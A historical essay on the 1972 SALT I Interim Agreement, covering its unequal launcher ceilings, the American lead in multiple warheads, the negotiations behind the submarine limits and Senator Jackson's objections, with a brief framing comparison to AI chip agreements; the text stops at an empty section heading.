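# Unequal missile limits in SALT I, the American lead in multiple warheads, and the comparison with AI

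## What the 1972 agreement limited and what it left free

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) were negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over long-range nuclear weapons. They began in November 1969 and ended on May 26, 1972, when President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range ballistic missile launchers on each side for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union about 2,358 launchers and the United States 1,710.

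American officials defended the unequal missile limits by pointing to a technical lead. Many American missiles carried, or soon would carry, several warheads aimed at separate targets, and the agreement did not limit warheads. People argued at the time over whether this was a good trade. An agreement on artificial intelligence could raise a similar question if it counted chips, which are physical objects, but left the parties free to compete on the quality of their models.

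### The weapons

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns for a few minutes, after which its payload coasts to the target on an arc through space. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are launched from land, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) from under the sea. Each launcher, a silo or a submarine tube, fires one missile. The warhead is the part that explodes. It travels inside a heat-resistant cone called the re-entry vehicle, and the two terms are almost interchangeable in the literature.

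The first missiles carried one warhead each. Later ones, such as the American Polaris submarine missile with its three warheads, carried several that separated and fell in a cluster around a single target. A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) system can send each warhead to its own target. When the main rocket burns out, a small maneuvering stage called the "bus" still holds all the warheads. The bus adjusts its speed and direction until a warhead released at that moment would fall on the first target, then releases one. It adjusts slightly for the second target and releases another. The warheads need no engines because each falls along the path it had at release. The bus has little fuel, so all the targets must lie within a limited area, but they can be many miles apart.

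Dividing a missile's payload among several warheads reduces its total explosive power. Brendan Green and Austin Long give the figures in their chapter of *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, 2016). The Minuteman III, an ICBM that the Air Force first deployed in 1970, could carry three warheads of 170 kilotons each (a kiloton equals a thousand tons of TNT), while earlier ICBMs had carried a single warhead of 1,200 kilotons. Poseidon, the submarine missile that followed in 1971, could carry up to 14 warheads of 40 kilotons each.

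The number of warheads of a given size that a missile can deliver depends on its throw-weight, the payload that the rocket can lift. The Soviet Union led in throw-weight, and its largest missile, the SS-9, carried a single re-entry vehicle of 9,500 or 13,500 pounds, according to the CIA's October 1972 intelligence estimate, *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*. American missiles were more accurate. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* put the typical miss at a quarter of a mile for American missiles and half a mile for Soviet ones, and reported that the Soviets relied on size to compensate. Accuracy matters more than yield against a concrete silo, so the Soviet lead in throw-weight could not be compared simply with the American lead in accuracy.

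### The articles and the Protocol

The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the signed text, *Interim Agreement* (1972), contains eight articles, a Protocol on submarines, and agreed and unilateral statements that matter about as much as the articles.

Article I forbids either side to start building additional fixed ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972. An agreed statement lets both sides finish silos that were under active construction on the day of signature. The text gives no number for land-based missiles. The figures usually cited come from the State Department (1972), in the June 10 letter that sent both agreements to the president. The department listed 1,054 American launchers in operation and none under construction, and estimated that the Soviets had 1,618 in operation or under construction. The Soviet "ceiling" on ICBMs was therefore an American estimate of what the Soviets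 already had or were building.

Article II bars the conversion of silos for light missiles, or for missiles of types deployed before 1964, into silos for modern heavy ones. In 1972 the SS-9 was the only modern heavy missile. The American Minuteman and the Soviet SS-11 and SS-13 were light, while the American Titan and the Soviet SS-7 and SS-8 were types deployed before 1964. The rule was meant to stop the Soviet Union from putting SS-9s into its SS-11 silos, of which the CIA counted 970. The Soviets already had 288 SS-9s in service and 25 new large silos under construction. As a side effect of the rule, they kept their heavy missiles, while the United States, which had no modern heavy missile, could not acquire any in silos for as long as the agreement lasted.

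The negotiators never agreed on how to define a "heavy" missile. They agreed that a side modernizing its silos could not enlarge their dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent. The American delegation then stated unilaterally that it would consider any missile "significantly greater" in volume than the SS-11 to be heavy. The Soviet delegation declined to join the statement. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner for SALT compliance, told the U.S. Senate in 1979 that the silo rule kept SS-9s out of SS-11 silos, and that no one working on the rule should have expected it to do more. The next Soviet light missile, the SS-19, was able to exceed the SS-11's volume by roughly 50 percent without breaking any agreed rule.

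Article III and the Protocol set numerical limits on submarines and their missiles. The United States could have up to 710 launch tubes on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 tubes on 62. But above a baseline of 656 American and 740 Soviet tubes, each new tube had to replace an older launcher, either a pre-1964 ICBM launcher or a tube on an older submarine. The country had to begin dismantling the old launcher by the time the replacement submarine started sea trials.

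| | United States | Soviet Union | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, working or under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 | State Department letter |
| Submarine tubes allowed before any retirement | 656 | 740 | Protocol |
| Submarine tubes, ceiling | 710 | 950 | Protocol |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 | Protocol |
| Older ICBM launchers available to trade in | 54 | 209 | State Department letter and CIA estimate |
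| All launchers, before or after trading in | 1,710 | about 2,358 | Sum |

The agreement allowed the Soviet Union about 2,360 launchers in total, about 38 percent more than the 1,710 it allowed the United States. The Soviet total is less than the sum of the separate limits, 1,618 land-based launchers and 950 submarine tubes, because the Soviets could reach 950 tubes only by giving up about 210 older launchers. The United States could likewise have either 1,054 land-based launchers and 656 tubes or 1,000 land-based launchers and 710 tubes.

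In the last days of the talks, Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, explained the baseline of 740 to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. American intelligence put the number of Soviet tubes in service or under construction between 708 and 752. According to *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* (Smith, 1972), the Americans took the ceiling of 950, subtracted the 209 old Soviet ICBMs, got 741, and rounded. Smith called the result "relatively safe" and "arbitrary". In October 1972 the CIA counted 516 Soviet tubes in service, so the Soviets could bring more than 220 others into operation before they had to retire anything.

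Article IV, the important one for the American case, permits "modernization and replacement" of the missiles and launchers that the agreement covers. The State Department explained in its letter that this allowed the United States to go on converting Minuteman silos to Minuteman III and Polaris tubes to Poseidon. A converted launcher still counted as one launcher, however many warheads its missile carried.

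Article V makes each side responsible for checking on the other by "national technical means", meaning satellites, radars and other sensors that work from outside the other's territory. Neither side may interfere with these or deliberately conceal things from them. This largely explains why the agreement counted launchers, since a satellite can photograph a silo or a submarine in a shipyard but cannot show how many warheads are under a nose cone.

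Under Article VI, questions about compliance go to a Standing Consultative Commission of the two governments. One such question arose early in 1973, when the Soviets began digging new silos, which would have violated Article I if missiles were to go in them. The Soviets said these were underground launch-control posts. According to a Pentagon paper attached to Connor's *SALT Compliance* (1976), a White House memorandum, American analysts came to think this was probably true, but they could find no feature that would rule out later conversion to missile silos, so the question stayed open. The Soviets also complained, among other things, about the shelters that the Air Force put over Minuteman silos during construction work.

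In Article VII the parties promise to keep negotiating and agree that the 1972 terms will not prejudice those of any later agreement. Article VIII keeps the agreement in force for five years unless a fuller one replaces it sooner, and lets either side withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" jeopardize its supreme interests. The agreement took effect on October 3, 1972.

The Interim Agreement could enter into force only if the ABM Treaty did. That treaty, which had no expiry date, banned nationwide defenses against ballistic missiles. Each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each and at least 1,300 kilometers between their centers. The treaty capped the radars that guide interceptors and prohibited sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems. It also banned interceptors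 with more than one independently guided warhead, but the Interim Agreement placed no such restriction on offensive missiles. The Soviets kept their system around Moscow, and the Americans kept the one they were building in North Dakota and abandoned a second in Montana. The two governments later cut the allowance to 100 interceptors each, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. During the talks, Smith had formally warned the Soviets that failure to reach fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years could be grounds for withdrawal.

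### What stayed outside

NATO (1973), a paper for the alliance's nuclear planners, noted that the offensive agreement placed no significant constraint on the quality of missiles or launchers, except for silo size, and did not cover long-range bombers or cruise missiles. Each side could put as many warheads on a missile as it could carry and make them as accurate as its engineers could manage.

The agreement did not limit bombers, a large omission because the United States had the lead in them. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 145 heavy bombers and 50 tankers. The agreement also left mobile ICBMs unlimited. The American delegation had wanted to ban them because a missile on a truck is hard to find and count, but the Soviets answered that neither side had any to freeze. The delegation settled for a nonbinding statement that it would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's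 objectives.

The longest dispute was over what the Americans called forward-based systems: American nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe and Asia or on carriers within reach of the Soviet Union. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the Soviets wanted "strategic" to cover any weapon that could reach the other side's territory. That definition would have included American bombers in Europe but not Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, which could not reach the United States. Washington refused, arguing that the aircraft were there to protect its allies from such missiles. The final agreement covered neither the aircraft nor the medium-range missiles.

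The Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, declared that the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 tubes, and that if the allies built more, the Soviet Union could build more to match. He added that the unequal submarine ceilings only partly made up for America's submarine bases abroad. Smith rejected the claim twice, the second time on the day the agreement was signed. The two governments therefore agreed on the numbers but not on the reason for the extra Soviet launchers. Washington saw them as offsetting American technology, while Moscow said that the submarine launchers, at least, compensated for American bases abroad and allied submarines.

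### Two numbers that do not match

The signed Protocol limited the United States to 710 submarine missiles, and the scan of the White House text in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* has the same figure. It is the sum of the 656 existing tubes and one more for each of the 54 old Titan missiles that the United States could retire. *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, mistakenly gives the limit as 744 missiles on 44 submarines, probably because someone ran 710 and 44 together.

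Some accounts give the Soviet ICBM figure as 1,607 instead of 1,618. Washington used 1,618 in 1972, and the CIA's October estimate divides it into 1,527 launchers in service and 91 under construction. According to the 1976 Pentagon paper, the original estimate counted all of the roughly 90 silos then under construction as missile silos, but analysts later judged some of them to be launch-control posts. Removing eleven would give 1,607. This is the likely explanation for the lower figure, though no document here does the subtraction explicitly. The right figure for the terms of the agreement is 1,618, and the difference is well under one percent.

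### Counting warheads

The agreement did not require either side to count warheads, so there is no agreed total for 1972, and published totals differ by far more than eleven warheads.

The land-based American force is the easy part. It had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 54 Titans. When the Air Force finished its conversion program, 550 of the Minutemen were Minuteman IIIs with three warheads, and the other 450, like the Titans, had one:

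550 × 3 + 450 + 54 = 2,154 warheads on 1,054 launchers.

Each conversion to Minuteman III added two warheads, so with *m* Minuteman IIIs in place the total was 1,054 + 2*m*. The completed force of the mid-1970s had 550 of them and therefore 2,154 warheads, close to the figure of about 2,200 in Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). In May 1972 *m* was still well short of 550, so the total was lower.

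Multiple warheads raised the count more at sea than on land. The 41 American submarines had 16 missile tubes each, or 656 in all. The Navy's program put Poseidon missiles in 31 of the submarines, which had 496 tubes. Each Poseidon could carry 14 warheads but usually carried about ten, so these submarines would hold about 4,960 warheads, or 6,944 with every missile full. The ten submarines that kept Polaris had 160 missiles with three warheads each, or 480 warheads. The total for the fleet was therefore about 5,440 warheads at the usual load and 7,424 at the maximum.

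The finished program has about 7,600 warheads on the same 1,710 land- and sea-based launchers that the agreement froze, an average of more than four per launcher. With Poseidon missiles fully loaded, the total is nearly 9,600.

Totals for 1972 differ partly because both conversions were still under way. Converting one submarine from Polaris to Poseidon raised the count by 112 at the usual load, so estimates made a few months apart could differ by several hundred. Analysts also had to decide whether to count each Polaris missile's three warheads, which could not be aimed separately, as three weapons or one. Across a full Polaris fleet, that choice changes the total by 1,312. Some totals also include the bombs aboard aircraft, while others cover only missiles.

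Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, gave one of the higher pairs of figures in a letter to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. He put the count at 5,900 American warheads to 3,700 Soviet. Other counts for the year are lower. The American number is plausible for a force partway through its conversion to multiple warheads, if it includes bombers. The Soviet number is hard to reproduce. The CIA's October estimate lists 1,527 ICBM launchers and 516 submarine tubes in service, 2,043 in all, and no deployed Soviet MIRVs. The agencies disagreed about whether a three-warhead version of the SS-9 had ever been meant as a MIRV, but they agreed that few, if any, were in service and that their warheads could not be aimed separately. Adding a second missile for each of the 134 unprotected launchers that could reload, and about 100 launchers at test ranges and training sites, brings the total to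 only around 2,280. The 145 Soviet bombers that were not tankers would have had to carry nearly ten weapons each to bring it to 3,700. Haig's Soviet figure may have been a projection of what the Soviets could deploy under the agreement, or it may have rested on a generous counting rule. Either way, it made the American lead look smaller than the CIA's launcher counts suggest.

The American lead in missile warheads was recent. Without MIRVs, and with each Polaris cluster counted as one weapon, the United States would have had 1,710 missile warheads to the Soviet Union's 2,043. Converting three submarines to Poseidon missiles was enough to put the United States ahead.

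## The case for accepting fewer launchers

On June 15, 1972, Nixon spoke to members of five congressional committees about the agreements he had signed in Moscow. He said he was not asking Congress to take his decision on "blind faith", according to the Nixon Foundation's *RN briefs congressional officials on arms reduction* (2011), and he referred their questions to Kissinger. The awkward question was why the United States had accepted a smaller missile force than the Soviet Union's. The administration had worked out its answer in secret talking points, the National Security Archive's *Special SALT Briefing Notes*. The notes are unsigned, but General Staff's transcription, also titled *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, attributes them to Kissinger's office in about May 1972.

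One criticism Kissinger's staff expected was that the agreement ratified Soviet superiority, since the Soviets could catch up in MIRVs while the Americans could not catch up in missile numbers. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, made much the same objection. Most of the staff's reply depended on what the two countries would have built without an agreement.

### The situation without an agreement

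The staff wanted Congress to judge the agreement against "the situation we would face in the absence of agreement" rather than against an ideal agreement with equal numbers. According to the notes, proposals to bring both sides down to a common level had failed, particularly because of the American lead in warheads. The Soviets presumably objected that equal launchers, with MIRVs on one side only, would have left the United States far ahead. American attempts to limit MIRVs had also failed.

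The United States also could not have built enough launchers to match the Soviets during the five-year Interim Agreement. It had no plans for more land-based launchers, and MIRV was its only active offensive missile program when the talks began. Its next missile submarine, then called ULMS (Undersea Long-range Missile System) and later Trident, was due in the 1980s. The staff thought that even the fastest possible schedule would deliver it in 1978 or 1979, after the agreement expired in October 1977. The number of American launchers was therefore not going to change during those five years, with or without a freeze. The Soviets, however, were producing eight or nine missile submarines a year.

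Kissinger used this point in early June, when he and Nixon rehearsed what they would tell congressional leaders. *321. Conversation Among President Nixon, the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records the exchange. Nixon planned to say that he had faced a choice between a crash building program and a limitation. Kissinger advised him not to concede that a crash program had been an option. He said he had met the Joint Chiefs of Staff three times about a crash submarine program, and they had told him it was impossible.

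Nixon and Kissinger had given Brezhnev a different account at the summit. In the Office of the Historian's *296. Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger mentions a "big speed-up" of the submarine program that Nixon had intended and then canceled because of SALT, and Nixon confirms that he had tentatively ordered one. Both accounts can be true if the speed-up would have moved the first boats from the 1980s to 1978 or 1979. But the two men presented the cancellation to Brezhnev as a concession, while Congress was to hear that the United States had had nothing to give up.

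The staff applied the same reasoning to missile defense. The plan for Safeguard, the American ABM program, included many more sites than the ABM Treaty allowed, but the staff saw no chance of getting the full system through Congress. Without a treaty, the Soviets could have deployed defenses across their country. The treaty protected the American lead in warheads, because a warhead is worth less if an interceptor is likely to destroy it. Kissinger nevertheless expected the ABM limits to cause more trouble in the Senate than the missile freeze would.

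Meanwhile, the United States could continue with everything it wanted to do. It could finish putting MIRVs on Minuteman and Poseidon missiles and develop ULMS and the B-1 bomber. The staff described the bargain as stopping part of the Soviet programs while the American ones continued.

### How many submarines the freeze prevented

Readers can check this claim against a forecast in the notes. The staff wrote that without an agreement, the Soviets could have 80 to 85 modern missile submarines with more than 1,000 missiles in five years.

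| After five years | Without an agreement | With the agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Soviet missile submarines | 80–85 | 62 | 18–23 |
| Missiles on those submarines | more than 1,000 | 950 | more than 50 |
| Soviet launchers, land and sea | more than 2,618 | about 2,358 | more than 260 |
| American launchers, land and sea | 1,710 | 1,710 | none |

The totals without an agreement assume that the Soviets would have kept all 1,618 of their land-based launchers and built no more of them. The Soviet lead in launchers would then have grown to at least 53 percent, compared with 38 percent under the agreement. The agreement lowers the projected Soviet total by 260 launchers, about 210 of them because of the rule on retiring old launchers and the rest because of the submarine ceiling.

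The forecast of 80 to 85 boats seems to rest on simple addition. Kissinger believed that the Soviets had 41 to 43 modern boats in service or under construction. Building eight or nine more a year for five years would add 40 to 45, for a total of 81 to 88. On May 19, a week before the signing, Kissinger gave Nixon a rounder figure, saying that nine boats a year would give the Soviets 90 by the end of the freeze (Office of the Historian, *248. Conversation Between President Nixon and his Assistant for National Security Affairs*).

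This sum may count some boats twice. Its starting figure includes submarines still in the shipyards, and if "eight or nine a year" meant boats completed, those submarines would also make up much of the next few years' output. The CIA counted 516 Soviet tubes in service in October 1972. Kissinger estimated that the older classes of submarine carried about 100 missiles. If the CIA's figure included those, about 416 tubes were on modern boats, which makes 26 boats at 16 tubes each. Five more years of production would have brought the fleet to between 66 and 71, only four to nine above the ceiling.

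The number of missiles would have exceeded its ceiling by even less. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Nixon that spring that the newest Soviet submarine had 12 tubes instead of 16 because its long-range missile was larger (Office of the Historian, *250. Conversation Among President Nixon, the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*). If the 16 or so boats already under construction had 16 tubes each and the later ones had 12, the Soviets would have had between 960 and 1,020 modern submarine missiles in service by late 1977. The ceiling of 950 would have prevented 10 to 70 of them.

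The freeze may have prevented nothing on land. The staff conceded that "perhaps the Soviets did not intend to go above present numbers", but added that now they could not. The notes include a yearly production rate for submarines but not for ICBMs. The agreement also let the Soviets finish the silos already under construction. The United States gained protection against the Soviets starting more silos, plus the limit on heavy missiles.

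Brezhnev also told Nixon at the summit that he was not sure the Soviet economy could produce 950 submarine missiles within the current Five-Year Plan. He was complaining about ULMS at the time and had good reason to make his own program look small. The Soviets did eventually reach the limit. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that they kept 30 missiles on older nuclear submarines and deployed 920 modern ones, for a total of 950. Because the Soviets stopped exactly at the limit, it seems they might well have built more without it, although they might also have treated it as a target.

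The counterfactual therefore supports the agreement, though less strongly than the contrast between 80 or more submarines and 62 suggests. Without the agreement, the Soviets would probably have had a few more submarines and would have kept some old launchers for longer. The United States gave up no launchers that it could have deployed by 1977, so it came out modestly ahead if only launchers count.

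Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a member of Kissinger's own staff, had seen another drawback. On April 5, he advised Kissinger on a Soviet position that left the Americans behind in both offensive and defensive weapons. Inequality might be unavoidable without an agreement, he wrote, but the United States could not accept it as the result of one. The Office of the Historian's *252. Editorial Note* quotes the memo. The position on launchers in the briefing notes a few weeks later was nearly the opposite. Sonnenfeldt's concern was reasonable, because a signed inequality can become the starting point for the next negotiation even if the text rules that out.

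Nixon seems to have felt this too. At the summit, Brezhnev suggested making the submarine figures permanent, and then having the agreement last ten years instead of five. Nixon turned down the first idea at once. "People can count", he said, and they would see that the United States was behind. He could defend the numbers as a temporary measure but did not want to defend a lasting settlement based on them.

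### What the Americans counted on the other side

The administration compared the agreement with having none, and also argued that launchers were a poor measure of strength. The Congressional Record (1972) account of the Senate debate lists multiple warheads, long-range bombers, overseas bases and general technological superiority as offsets to the smaller number of launchers.

According to the notes, MIRVs would roughly double the number of warheads on the Minuteman force. American submarines were quieter than Soviet ones, spent more of their time within range of their targets and had longer-range missiles. Soviet submarine missiles were not accurate enough to threaten American silos. The staff also claimed a lead in equivalent megatonnage, a measure of destructive power that gives less weight to very large warheads because the area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its yield.

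The staff understated the American lead in bombers. They compared about 450 American B-52s with about 190 Soviet heavy bombers, but the Soviet figure evidently included about 50 tankers. Without the tankers, the American lead was about three to one. About 280 of the B-52s were to be fitted to carry up to 20 short-range attack missiles each.

The staff also had an answer to critics who said the Soviets would catch up in MIRVs. The United States could respond by adding nearly 1,000 warheads to the remaining Minuteman missiles and another 1,500 to 2,000 to its submarines. These numbers are consistent with the size of the force, since two extra warheads on each of the 450 single-warhead Minutemen makes 900, and filling 496 Poseidon missiles with 14 warheads instead of ten adds 1,984. But a fully loaded Poseidon has a shorter range, so its submarine has to patrol closer to the Soviet Union. The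 Soviets also had larger missiles, which gave them more room for warheads than the Americans had.

The staff also expected the American position to improve over the five years. ULMS would be ready at about the end of that period, and its new missile would be ready for existing submarines. The missile's range of 4,000 nautical miles would let the submarines fire from 35 million square miles of ocean instead of 4 million. The B-1 and a better defense for missile silos would also be well advanced. The Soviets would therefore enter the next negotiation facing several new American weapons, while their own building programs had stopped or slowed.

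The United States could withdraw if the Soviet force became threatening before then, but this was a limited safeguard. Withdrawal would have freed both countries to build launchers, and only the Soviets had production lines running. The Americans could already add as many warheads as they liked without withdrawing. For the first five years, the right to withdraw was mainly useful as a threat to damage relations or as a way out of the limits on missile defense.

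### How the submarine ceiling came about

The Soviets at first preferred to leave submarines out of the agreement. Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, negotiated their inclusion largely through a private channel. Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, describe how Kissinger and Dobrynin had used this channel in early 1971 to tie a freeze on offensive weapons to the ABM Treaty, without telling the secretary of state, the secretary of defense or Smith. The two men left open exactly which weapons the freeze would cover.

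In January 1972 Dobrynin outlined three possibilities: no limit on submarines, a limit on the number of boats, or a limit on the total number of missiles, which each side could divide between land and sea. In *230. Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told Smith that Dobrynin had also asked why Washington wanted any limit when it was starting a new submarine program. Kissinger had replied that each new American missile would replace an old one.

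Kissinger began to offer the Soviets better terms on March 9. According to the Office of the Historian's *56. Memorandum of Conversation*, he told Dobrynin that a later cut-off date would allow the Soviets some extra submarines, and that converting their older G-class and H-class boats would add six more. Then, "thinking out loud", he suggested that the Soviets might also trade a few of their oldest land-based missiles for submarines. Dobrynin asked what total this would allow, and Kissinger promised to find out.

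On April 6 Dobrynin reported that Moscow still thought it would be very difficult to include submarines. Kissinger answered that the United States was already accepting inferiority in land-based missiles and at best equality in missile defense. If the agreement left out submarines, he said, the Americans would need some advantage in missile defense to compensate.

Later that month Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow, where Brezhnev handed him a paper that listed 62 submarines and 950 launchers. The figure of 62 had come from Kissinger himself, who explained its origin on May 25 to Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers, according to the Office of the Historian's *277. Memorandum of Conversations*. Kissinger had started with the 41 to 43 modern boats that American intelligence believed the Soviets had. Converting the G and H classes brought the total to 48, and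 exchanging the old ICBMs brought it to 62. He had passed these figures to Dobrynin, and Brezhnev then presented them as a Soviet offer. By May 1, according to the Miller Center's log of an Oval Office tape, Nixon's advisers were discussing the support of Laird, the CIA director Richard Helms and Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, for Brezhnev's proposals.

The two sides then spent May arguing over how the Soviets would reach 62 boats. Starting from a base of 48 modern boats would let the Soviets add about six to the 41 to 43 they had before retiring anything. In *288. Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger (1972) instructed Smith on May 21 that a base of 48 was unacceptable unless it included older boats. He wrote that some of the G and H classes had to be retired "for Congressional reasons".

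At the May 25 meeting Smirnov multiplied 48 boats by 16 tubes and offered a baseline of 768 missiles. Kissinger wanted 740, including about 100 missiles on the older boats. He told the Soviets that he had no difficulty with the ceilings of 62 submarines and 950 missiles, but that he did with the interim, because the administration had to be able to tell Congress that new submarines were replacing old weapons.

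By the time talks resumed at 11:30 that night, the Soviets had agreed to count the missiles on their nuclear-powered H-class submarines within the 740. They refused to count some 70 on the diesel-powered G-class. Kissinger proposed leaving the G-class missiles out of the total unless the Soviets replaced them with modern ones, and both sides settled on this. He later calculated that the Soviets would have to dismantle 240 old missiles to deploy 950 modern ones.

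This was less than his colleagues in Washington had asked for. Laird, Helms, Moorer and Kenneth Rush, the deputy defense secretary, had cabled that a limit of 950 covering every type of submarine, including the G-class, was essential, and that they would rather delay the agreement than do without it. The difference was small in practice because the G-class was obsolete, and Kissinger doubted that putting modern missiles on those boats would be worth the trouble.

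### Why Moscow thought it deserved more

The Soviets thought their larger numbers were too small to make up for America's advantages in geography and bases. At the summit Brezhnev spoke of a "considerable territorial disadvantage" and said he had wanted a larger lead than 48 submarines to America's 41. Smirnov told Kissinger that Soviet naval officers thought even the agreed figures extremely small, given America's geography and forward bases. On May 17 Moscow instructed its delegation to declare that later negotiations should cover dismantling American submarine bases abroad. Kissinger (1972) passed the text to Smith and warned that the United States must not appear to share this premise. The Soviet delegation's formal claim also covered British and French submarines.

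The point about geography was fair. A submarine based close to its patrol area spends more time in range of its targets, so a navy with forward bases can keep the same number of missiles ready with fewer boats. The American briefing notes listed better time on station and the "geographical advantage" of forward bases among the reasons not to worry about the Soviet lead in submarine missiles.

Kissinger accepted the Soviet argument in private. On May 25, while pressing for the retirement of old submarines, he reminded the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the deal would give Moscow 50 percent more submarines and 300 more missiles than the Americans had. "That is a compensation for geographic inequality," he said. The next day, Smith formally rejected the Soviet claim to compensation. Kissinger may have said this only to close the deal, but the Soviets had good reason to think that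 Washington understood the bargain as they did.

The disagreement affected what each side would want next. If the extra Soviet submarines offset American bases, nothing had yet offset American MIRVs, and Moscow was entitled to catch up. But Washington told Congress that the submarines offset MIRVs, in which case a Soviet MIRV program would upset the bargain. Brezhnev later told Kissinger that his government had signed even though it was behind in multiple warheads, according to the Office of the Historian's *60. Memorandum of Conversation*. He described this as a Soviet sacrifice for a humane goal and did not suggest that extra launchers had made up for it.

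The Soviets were also suspicious of the timing. In February Dobrynin complained that ULMS seemed "neatly timed to start right after the expiration date" of a freeze, according to the Office of the Historian's *232. Editorial Note*. In early March he said that the program had shaken many people in Moscow, himself included. In the Office of the Historian's *54. Memorandum of Conversation*, he says it must look as if the Americans wanted to stop the Soviet program while they tooled up their own. Kissinger's staff would tell Congress something very similar in favor of the agreement.

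Brezhnev complained to Nixon about ten new American submarines with 24 missiles each, which he had read about in the *Washington Post*. He said the United States would end up with "a significant superiority", and that once it had built a pilot boat the rest would come off the assembly line "like pancakes". Nixon and Kissinger assured him that no new boat would enter service during the freeze, and that under a permanent agreement the new boats would replace old ones. In June, Kissinger told Nixon that Brezhnev had heard the same kind of objections from the Soviet defense minister, Andrei Grechko, that Jackson was raising in Washington. Kissinger apparently knew of their conversation from intelligence.

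### What Nixon wanted from the deal

In private Nixon cared a good deal about staying ahead in quality, at least at sea. He told Laird and Kissinger that spring that submarines were an area "we've got to be ahead in", and he wanted to be sure that an agreement would not stop ULMS. He said the Joint Chiefs and the State Department favored a limit on submarine missiles more strongly than he did. He feared that the Soviets would close the gap in the one area where the United States led, and that critics would say he "got took".

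On May 19, Nixon had just met congressional leaders when Kissinger reported that Jackson had gone "through the roof", mainly over missile defense. "Maybe we don't want a deal?" Nixon said. Kissinger defended the agreement, and Nixon himself listed the offsets (MIRV, ULMS, aircraft and the old ICBMs that the Soviets would give up) and told Kissinger to emphasize them. He was still uneasy, because he had taken a strong stand in Vietnam and did not want to throw away the credit for it over SALT. Later in the conversation, Kissinger told him that the only alternative was no agreement, with the Soviets building nine submarines a year.

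Nixon also gave up an option he did not expect to use. Brezhnev asked for a private assurance that the Americans would not build the three extra submarines the Protocol allowed them, and Nixon wrote to him that he had no plans to build them. Kissinger insisted in June that this was a statement of fact and not a secret agreement, since the Navy did not want the submarines and Nixon could change his plans.

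Nixon probably valued SALT most for its diplomatic and political effect, which helps to explain why he could accept fewer launchers, provided that the new submarine went ahead and he could persuade Congress he had not been cheated. On the tapes he can sound indifferent to arms control. Garrity and Mahan found that in 1971 he and Kissinger sometimes questioned whether it was worth much in itself, and that they treated SALT as one part of a wider effort to give Moscow a stake in good relations. Nixon told Haig that progress on Vietnam, a summit and the opening to China might be worth more politically. But he then told his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, that he had deliberately played SALT down to Haig and that it was "enormously important". Garrity and Mahan suggest that his skepticism may have been a defense against disappointment, or a way to keep Kissinger in check.

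## The case for equal numbers and the Jackson Amendment

On May 26, 1972, the day of the signing, the White House cabled Kissinger in Moscow that the groups it had briefed on SALT were mostly supportive and that the real problem, as expected, was Henry Jackson. Jackson voted with liberals on domestic matters, but he wanted large defense budgets and distrusted détente, the policy of easing relations with Moscow. He had already issued a statement predicting "an accelerated technological arms race". He argued that the agreements held the United States to a quarter of the Soviet missile payload, left the Soviets free to multiply their warheads, and allowed them to match and then greatly outnumber the American submarine fleet. The State Department's historians summarize the statement in a note to Kissinger's reply, *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs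 (Kissinger)*.

### Why the warhead lead did not satisfy Jackson

Jackson did not deny that the United States had more warheads, but he doubted that the lead would last. In June, Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the agreement had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had "a significant advantage", as Kieninger (2016) recounts in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. Jackson thought the United States should not rely on that kind of advantage. "You cannot freeze technology," he said, and in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers" (*Baltimore Sun* editorial, in the Congressional Record, 1972). The Soviets could put MIRVs on their missiles once they learned to make them, while the agreement stopped the Americans from adding launchers to catch up.

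Once both sides had MIRVs, the side with the larger missiles could carry more warheads. A 1969 forecast gives an idea of the scale. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which Gerard Smith directed while he led the SALT delegation, expected the Soviets to be able to put eight warheads on each SS-9 by 1978, according to Kieninger. The agreement allowed 313 missiles of that size:

313 × 8 = 2,504 warheads.

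The American land-based force would have 2,154 warheads after its conversion to MIRVs. The Soviets could exceed that number with less than a fifth of their silos, although American submarines would still carry several thousand more warheads.

Jackson pressed the administration's witnesses on how soon this might happen. Lieutenant General Royal Allison, a member of the SALT delegation, speculated that the Soviets would not equip all their SS-9s with MIRVs as accurate as Jackson's question assumed. Smith saw no possibility that the Soviets could destroy 95 percent of American ICBMs within five years. Both answers appear in the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979). But Smith's answer covered only the agreement's five-year term, and Jackson worried at least as much that a later treaty would make the unequal ceilings permanent.

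### Van Cleave's testimony

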